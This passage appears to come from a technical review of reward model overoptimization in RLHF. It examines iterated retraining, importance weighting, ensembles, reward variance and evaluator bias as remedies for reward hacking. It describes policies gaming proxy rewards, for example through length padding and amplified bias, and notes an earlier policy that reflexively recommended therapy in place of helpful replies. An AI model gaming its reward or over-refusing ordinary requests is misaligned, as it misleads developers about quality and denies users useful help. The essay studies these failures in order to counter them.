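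The formula must also fail when k is large, because the rounds get shorter and rely on the part of the curve near the origin, where the slope is infinite. In the example above, the formula predicts that 21 rounds would produce more gold reward at 41 nats than a perfect reward model could under the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for normally distributed rewards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and left experiments with several rounds to later work.

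Even if experiments confirmed the predicted gain, it might not come from better coverage. Four rounds that each add the same amount of new data use four times as many labels as one round, and more labels of any kind tend to improve a reward model.

### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop for four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts, trained a proxy reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

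Overoptimization became less severe from round to round. When the researchers trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy each time, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed and the gold–KL frontier rose. The improvements shrank after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every version of the loop they tried.

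They compared three ways of choosing the training data, each time restarting from the reference policy and using only the newest reward model. For the fourth round, the choices were:

| Training data | Comparisons | Policies that wrote the responses | Gold reward above about 200 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, for comparison | 1,000 | Reference policy | Falls below zero |
| Latest comparisons only | 1,000 | Policy from round three | Stays positive |
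| Fixed-size mix from all rounds | 1,000 | Reference policy and policies from rounds one to three | Stays positive |
| All comparisons combined | 4,000 | Reference policy and policies from rounds one to three | Stays positive |

Combining all the comparisons gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But this reward model had four times as much data as the one trained on the fixed-size mix, and both used responses from the same policies. Its advantage over that model therefore shows the benefit of more data and doesn't support any particular explanation of overoptimization.

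Contrasting the first round with the fixed-size mix is more informative because both reward models learned from 1,000 comparisons. Only the first led to a collapse at high KL divergence, so the improvement must have come from which responses the data contained. On average, only about 250 comparisons in the mix came from each policy.

The improvement also carried over to new prompts. Wolf and colleagues used separate prompts to train the reward models, optimize the policies and evaluate the results. If the reward model's errors were independent across responses, correcting the scores of some exploited responses would not have helped with other prompts. The result is some of the best evidence for the extrapolation account and against the version of the noise account that assumes independent errors.

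Improvement from retraining doesn't rule out every kind of shared error. For example, if the reward models had all extended a preference for length too far, comparisons between very long answers could correct that mistake.

The experiment also lacked a control reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy alone. Developers with a fixed labeling budget need that control to decide whether to collect all their labels at the start. Bai and colleagues' controlled experiment suggests they should not, though it used much larger models and datasets.

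Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With the smaller proxies, none of these methods clearly outperformed using the newest reward model alone. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each performed, by the fourth round, nearly as well as combining all the data.

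### Where each round starts

Each round, the policy can start from the reference policy, from the previous round's final policy, or from an average of the weights of the previous round's starting and final policies. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

With the fixed-size mix of comparisons, results improved in every round when the policy restarted from the reference policy. When it instead continued from the previous policy, it became overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from averaged weights led to steady improvement on average, but runs that had become badly overoptimized did not recover.

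This result doesn't show that retraining failed to correct the reward model. A policy that continued through all four rounds was optimized for 24,000 steps, while one that restarted was optimized for only 6,000 in its final round. The continued policy's responses also became less varied, so a corrected reward model might favor a good response that the policy no longer writes. The reward models in the two versions were trained on responses from different policies, so the starting point wasn't the only difference between the versions.

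*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related problem in iterative DPO, where each round usually uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If noisy labels have skewed that policy, the next round trains against a flawed reference, and the errors may grow.

Restarting also makes these results a poor test of Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. When the policy restarts, the final reward model must stay reliable over the whole distance. Continuing from the previous policy matches the formula more closely, and that version did worst. But the formula divides a fixed distance into short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues optimized for the full 6,000 steps in each round, so the experiments did not test whether several short rounds would have produced the predicted gain.

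### Giving new weight to old comparisons

New labels change both the amount of information in the dataset and the kinds of responses it covers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, avoids this problem by reweighting the original comparisons before each new round. The weight for a comparison between responses a and b is:

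weight = (π(a) · π(b)) / (π_ref(a) · π_ref(b))

Importance weighting reweights the original comparisons so that, with enough data, the reward model fits them as if the current policy had written the responses. The labels don't change, so any benefit must come from matching the training data to the current policy. In principle, importance weighting is therefore a cleaner test of distribution shift than collecting new labels.

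The theory behind it assumes that the reward model is too simple to fit human preferences perfectly. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and the weights move those errors to responses that the current policy rarely writes. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a reward model with only four hidden units was accurate near the starting policy but became unreliable as the policy moved. Retraining it with the weights brought the policy close to the best solution within three rounds.

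In experiments with language models, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 278,496 pairs of responses. They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter policy had an average win rate of 73.6% against the reference summaries after three rounds, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO.

The weights can explain only part of this gain, because the method also measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. Ackermann and colleagues tested the changes separately in single runs:

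| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from a later policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |
| Full method, four rounds | 74.4% |
| Full method, five rounds | 74.9% |

Keeping the original reward model and only lowering the KL penalty produced about two thirds of the improvement from three rounds of retraining. The lower penalty let the policy move further from the reference policy, which should have made it worse if the original reward model had already become unreliable. Much of the gain therefore came from optimizing further against the original reward model.

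The weights were also nearly equal. Raw weights vary so much that a few comparisons can dominate training, so in the language model experiments the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 and capped them. Even if the current policy is e⁴⁰ times less likely than the reference policy to write the two responses in a pair, that pair still gets a weight of about 0.96. No weight can exceed 1.005. Increasing the exponent to 0.03 did not improve the win rate.

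When the weights are nearly equal, the retrained reward model is close to a second copy trained on the same data. A second copy could help even without any weighting if its errors differ from the first's, because the policy would no longer be rewarded for exploits that only worked on the first. This would resemble the benefit of an ensemble. Retraining with exactly equal weights would show how much the weighting contributes, but the published comparisons don't include that control.

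Longer rounds, with less frequent retraining of the reward model, led to higher gold reward, including at the same KL divergence. This is further evidence against a simple explanation based on distribution shift. If the reward model's reliability depended mainly on how recently it had been adapted to the policy, more frequent retraining should have helped. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that longer rounds did better because the critic needs time to become accurate after each reset. If so, the fault is in the training procedure and might be hiding a real benefit from more frequent retraining.

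*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts a reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. The policy learned faster and reached a higher true reward on a separate test, which again suggests that distribution shift matters. Methods such as R2M and the one in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also train the reward model on the current policy's responses, but use the reward model's own scores instead of new labels.

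### Why some overoptimization remains

An exploit, such as padding, can be harder to correct when the policy uses it in nearly every response. Comparing two padded responses doesn't show whether padding is good or bad. If a policy pads half its responses, half of the pairs sampled from it will contain one padded and one unpadded response, but if it pads 99% of them, only about 2% of pairs will. Collecting responses from several versions of the policy, as Bai and colleagues did, can make these mixed pairs more common.

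The same effect can weaken a bias that the labels favor. In *Alignment Tampering*, the preference data favored biased responses, and early rounds of optimization made nearly every response biased. Later rounds amplified the bias less, because most new pairs contained two biased responses and so didn't train the reward model to score bias any higher. Win rates also improved less in these rounds. A bias can therefore shrink during retraining even if no labeler marks it as a fault, so its decline isn't proof that it came from extrapolation.

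An exploit can also persist because labelers were asked the wrong question. Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, for example, recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The researchers had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply would look like. More labels of this kind might not have helped, because a flat refusal may well be the least harmful response. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on more prompts that called for helpfulness, and they planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

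Labeler error can't explain the overoptimization that remained in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, since they treated the gold model's preferences as the truth. But the proxy reward model in every round started from the same pretrained network, so an error from pretraining could have returned each time.

Noise is another possible cause, because even the largest dataset contained only 4,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. But noise could explain the remaining decline only if the errors had heavy tails or were larger for worse responses.

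The reward model may also have lagged behind the policy. In each round, it learned from responses written by earlier policies, and the new policy then had 6,000 steps to move beyond them. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same average and spread. In every round, the distributions became less alike at high KL divergence, once the policy had moved past the kind of responses in the reward model's training data. But this measure doesn't compare the two scores for each response, so a proxy that exactly reversed the gold model's ranking could still produce a similar distribution.

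More rounds of retraining would not necessarily close the gap. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem showing that repeated retraining converges on a stable reward model, one that would not change if developers optimized against it and trained it again. The theorem assumes that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning often violates this assumption. If two kinds of response have almost equal scores, a slight correction can make the policy switch from one to the other, and the next reward model must then be trained on a different set of responses.

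## Why a remedy's success can mislead about the cause

Ensembles, larger reward models and retraining have all reduced overoptimization in some experiments. But a remedy's success supports one account of the cause only if success was less likely under the others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true)

Suppose reward models either make different errors (A) or share the same ones (B). An ensemble would probably help in both cases, because it also averages out ordinary noise. If its chance of success is 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, success multiplies the odds of A by only 1.125, which should raise a 50% belief in A to about 53%. Failure would be more informative. Its chance is 0.1 under A and 0.2 under B, so it would halve the odds of A.

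The survival of one exploit can be much more informative. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, summaries grew longer whether the policy was trained on any single member of the ensemble or on all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that this has a 0.9 chance of happening if reward models share their errors and a 0.1 chance if each extrapolates in its own way. The result then shifts the odds toward shared errors by a factor of 9, and it would take about 19 independent successes of the first kind to cancel that shift. The result doesn't count against the possibility that the reward models all extrapolate in the same direction, because they would then produce the same exploit.

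Flaws in an experiment can make a remedy succeed whatever the cause. Both probabilities then approach 1, and success reveals almost nothing.

### Matching the amount of optimization

A remedy that only makes the policy change more slowly will delay overoptimization whatever the cause, so the delay doesn't help identify the cause. The KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments seems to have worked this way, which they could see because they plotted gold reward against KL divergence instead of training time.

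Comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy works within one algorithm but not between algorithms. Suppose PPO teaches a policy to open every response with a greeting that the reference policy used 1% of the time, and changes nothing else. The divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, the same as from choosing the best of 270 samples. Yet the greeting may affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that best-of-n often has a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same divergence. If a researcher tested a remedy using best-of-n but tested the ordinary reward model using PPO, they could easily mistake this difference between algorithms for an effect of the remedy.

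PPO and best-of-n compare differently when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that PPO at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher. PPO can therefore look inefficient or better in the end, depending on the measure.

When a remedy changes the proxy, as ensembles and reward transforms do, methods can't be compared by proxy reward. Researchers can instead compare the highest gold reward each method reaches. A remedy that only slows optimization will reach the same peak later. The sigmoid reward that Fu and colleagues proposed did little by this test, since it barely raised the best win rate.

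Published claims conflict even for PPO alone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues measured no such benefit. Different training settings may explain the disagreement.

### Reward variance and training speed

A policy can also change slowly because the reward model gives nearly the same score to all its usual responses, which leaves PPO and related methods with a weak training signal. *Reward variance* measures the spread of these scores for a given prompt, whereas accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses.

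Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often, listed here from worst to best:

| Reward model | Scores | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Second | 0.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 5 of 6 | 0.17 |

Training with the second reward model will quickly steer the policy away from the two worst answers, but will eventually lead it to favor the second-best answer over the best. The first reward model ranks all the answers correctly, but training with it will take much longer to have any effect.

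*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen however accurate the reward model is. The time a policy needs to raise its gold reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3), so the bound grows as the reward variance shrinks. In the example, it would be about 11 times as high for the first reward model, other things being equal. The gradient starts out small, and the proof shows that it also can't grow quickly.

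They tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a separate reward model that supplied the gold scores. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of response pairs, some from the starting policy and the rest from a public dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the reward models compared as follows:

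| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), a learned proxy worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is usually harmful, because there were few reward models and it came partly from the one whose rewards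 were deliberately squeezed into a narrow range. With longer training, the learned proxies lost their early lead because gold reward leveled off sooner with them and could start to fall.

A remedy can appear to work because it changes how fast the policy learns. If it reduces reward variance, learning slows, and the experiment may end before the policy has had time to overoptimize. Averaging the scores of several reward models can have this effect, because differences between their scores partly cancel. If a remedy increases reward variance, gold reward rises sooner, and in a short run the reward model looks more accurate than it is.

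The second possibility complicates the case for training on the policy's own responses. In the table, using only pairs from the policy raises accuracy on its responses by about seven points, as expected if extrapolation is the cause, but it also doubles the reward variance. If the policy is better after a few epochs, either change could be the reason. Better evidence that coverage matters comes from Razin and colleagues, who found that proxies with low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking.

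Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because it also magnifies the noise in the gradient estimates. A better control is to train every run past its peak and compare gold reward at equal KL divergence. In these experiments, the more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower divergence, even when they took longer. Best-of-n provides another check because it involves no training, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. If a remedy helps PPO but not best-of-n, it may be changing the speed of training, although ordinary best-of-n is also a weak test of extrapolation.

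### Remedies that do several things at once

An ensemble can reduce noise and, under conservative rules, penalize disagreement among its members. Razin and colleagues point out that it can also speed up training. A single reward model may give almost equal scores to every likely response to some prompt, so the policy learns little from that prompt. Adding other reward models makes this less likely. An ensemble could therefore produce a better policy than a single model even if the single model made no systematic errors.

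A good control keeps all of a remedy's effects except the one being tested. To test a disagreement penalty, researchers could shuffle the penalties among the responses to each prompt. The penalties would be as large as before but would no longer indicate which responses the reward models disagreed on. If the shuffled version worked equally well, disagreement would not be the reason for the improvement. The R2M experiments included a similar control, which replaced the policy's hidden states with random noise.

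The matching control for retraining is an equal number of new labels on the reference policy's responses, which Wolf and colleagues' experiments did not include.

### Evaluators that share the proxy's errors

A remedy can appear to work because the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used T5-XXL as their main evaluator, but it was trained on the same preference data as the proxy reward models, so its errors might be correlated with theirs. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare responses. They ran each comparison eight times in each order and took the majority verdict.

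Ensembles did better than single reward models under both evaluators, but the two evaluators gave different results for how much overoptimization remained in policies trained with 3-billion-parameter reward models. T5-XXL's scores for summaries were still rising at the weakest KL penalty, whereas PaLM 2's win rates fell at high divergence, showing more reward hacking. If the researchers had used only T5-XXL, they would still have correctly preferred ensembles but would have underestimated the remaining overoptimization.

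Evaluators that agree about an ordinary policy's responses may also disagree after a remedy changes the policy. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), the correlation between two AI judges' accuracy scores fell from 0.62 to 0.31 after training with an added reward model. The paper suggests that training changed the responses in ways the judges evaluated differently. A simpler possibility is that the responses became more alike in quality, which would lower the correlation even if each judge was as reliable as before.

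Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that more statistics on the reward models' own scores can't reveal an error the models share. If every reward model wrongly gave padded answers an extra point, the scores would look the same as if padding really were worth a point. Researchers need some outside measure of quality to tell these cases apart.

A noisy outside evaluator can cause the opposite mistake, making reward models seem to share errors when they don't. Researchers estimate each reward model's error by subtracting the evaluator's score from the model's score, so when the evaluator scores a response too low, every reward model seems to overrate it. If five reward models make independent errors with a variance of 1, and the evaluator's errors have a variance of 0.5, the estimated errors will have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or a third, even though the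 true correlation is zero.

Afrin and Shihab use two evaluators to remove this illusion. They measure one reward model's error against the first evaluator and another's against the second, then compute the covariance between the two measured errors. The evaluators' own errors cancel on average if they are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. Two similar language models would probably not meet this condition, so Afrin and Shihab recommend evaluators that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge.

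### Settings chosen by gold reward

Researchers in a synthetic experiment can see the gold reward, which developers never can. Coste and colleagues used it to choose the KL penalty for each method in their main PPO comparison. With noisy labels, final gold reward was highest with a coefficient of 0.1 for mean aggregation and 0.01 for the other methods. The comparison therefore shows what each method can achieve when someone already knows the right setting. It can also hide overoptimization, because a penalty is less likely to be chosen if gold reward falls under it.

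Choosing the best setting also favors methods with more settings to try. Suppose every setting is equally good, but chance makes final gold reward vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of five KL penalties will look about 0.12 better than the average. A variance-penalized ensemble also has a weight on the variance to tune. Trying four weights with each KL penalty gives 20 combinations, and the best of them will look about 0.19 better than the average.

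Such luck probably doesn't explain the main result. Coste and colleagues also reported results for every KL penalty they tried, and with noisy labels the conservative ensembles matched or beat the average single model at all of them. Most weights on the variance also worked about equally well. Smaller differences, such as those between aggregation rules, are harder to trust.

In a fairer test, researchers would give each method the same number of trials and choose settings using only data a developer would have, such as a few hundred human comparisons. They would then measure gold reward once, on new prompts, because settings that fit a small sample may not fit other prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned an AI judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, agreement was only 51.9%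 on the full suite of 54 repositories.

### Tests that stop too early

A remedy that only postpones overoptimization looks like a cure if the experiment ends soon enough. With best-of-n sampling, experiments end early because each additional nat of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, which corresponds to only 8.4 nats and took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts.

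The parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n suggests that sampling up to n = 12,500 can miss much of the decline in gold reward. On that curve, gold reward falls 10% below its peak only when the divergence reaches 1.73 times its value at the peak. Gold reward would have to peak below about 4.9 nats, or n = 360, for that decline to appear by n = 12,500. If a remedy moved the peak to 8.4 nats, the divergence at n = 12,500, researchers would need about six million samples per prompt to see the same decline.

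Coste and colleagues acknowledge that overoptimization was hard to observe in the range they tested, and they used noisy labels to make it more visible. Their results with clean labels provide little evidence about whether ensembles prevent a decline under best-of-n, because there was hardly any decline even with single reward models.

Their 10,000-step PPO runs are better evidence. The researchers concluded from them that the ensembles' performance would probably stay close to optimal however long optimization continued. But those runs used a KL penalty, and a penalized policy can settle at a fixed divergence and stop changing, after which extra steps don't test the remedy any further. A stronger test would weaken the penalty until gold reward fell or proxy reward stopped rising. If neither happened, the researchers could claim only that the remedy worked up to the highest divergence they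 reached.

### Random and systematic label errors

Unlike the labels that Coste and colleagues flipped at random, human mistakes may follow a pattern, and the pattern matters as much as the error rate. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. The following two groups of labelers both make mistakes 25% of the time:

| Kind of pair | Correct choices, random mistakes | Correct choices, bias toward length |
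|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 75% | 100% |
| Shorter response is better | 75% | 50% |

If labelers make random mistakes, the better response still wins most comparisons, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will rank responses correctly, although it will understate the differences between them. An ensemble can do this with fewer comparisons if its members have memorized different wrong labels. If labelers are biased toward longer responses, a short response wins only half the time even when it is better, so every reward model will learn to give length some credit. Collecting more data from these labelers or adding more reward models will not correct this.

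Random label flips therefore create a problem that ensembles are good at solving. Eisenstein and colleagues, who relied mostly on human labels, reached a more negative conclusion about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization. The difference in labels may be part of the reason, but the two groups also used different models, tasks and training procedures.

A controlled comparison would keep the gold model and the error rate fixed and change only the pattern of mistakes. For example, researchers could flip a quarter of the labels at random in one dataset, and in another flip the same number only where the shorter response had won. If an ensemble helped with the first dataset but not the second, its success with random errors would not be evidence that it can handle labeler bias. The *Alignment Tampering* experiments were close to the second case, and averaging the weights of several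 biased reward models did not stop the bias from growing.

### Using a remedy without a diagnosis

Developers could reply that they need better policies, not explanations. If a remedy raises quality by a measure they trust, they can use it without knowing why it works. Some remedies may even work against opposite faults. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers two ways an AI judge can go wrong, and three sources of responses for people to label in order to correct it:

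| Fault in the judge | Labels on the original model's responses | Labels on the optimized model's responses | Envelope sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates rare responses | Fault remains | Fault repaired | Fault repaired |
| Underrates typical responses | Fault repaired | Fault remains | Fault repaired |

If the reward model overrates some responses, the original model rarely writes them, but the optimized model writes them often. If it underrates some responses, optimization drives the model away from them, so its samples no longer include them. Envelope sampling draws from a distribution that covers both kinds of response, so developers don't need to know which error the reward model makes.

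This is a good argument for broad remedies when the cause is unknown. But a diagnosis would let developers use all their labels where the judge is wrong. Without one, they might also draw the wrong conclusion from a remedy's success. A team that had repaired the first fault by labeling the optimized model's responses could try the same method on the second and fail to correct it.

Wang and colleagues recommend a broad approach for another reason. They regard exploitation as an inevitable result of rewards that compress too much into one score, optimization without limits, and evaluators that never change, so they want developers to work on all three instead of patching individual behaviors. But developers with a limited budget still have to choose, and they could waste it on careful expert labels when the errors are random, or on an ensemble when the labelers are biased.

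Developers who don't know why a remedy worked also can't easily tell whether it will keep working when the policy changes. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the highest gold reward differed from policy to policy. If developers knew that one of these reward models had succeeded by speeding up training, they could check its reward variance on the next policy instead of having to repeat the whole experiment.

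The case for doing without a diagnosis also depends on a measure of quality that developers can trust. They can't trust a gold model trained on labelers' choices if the labelers share the reward model's mistake.
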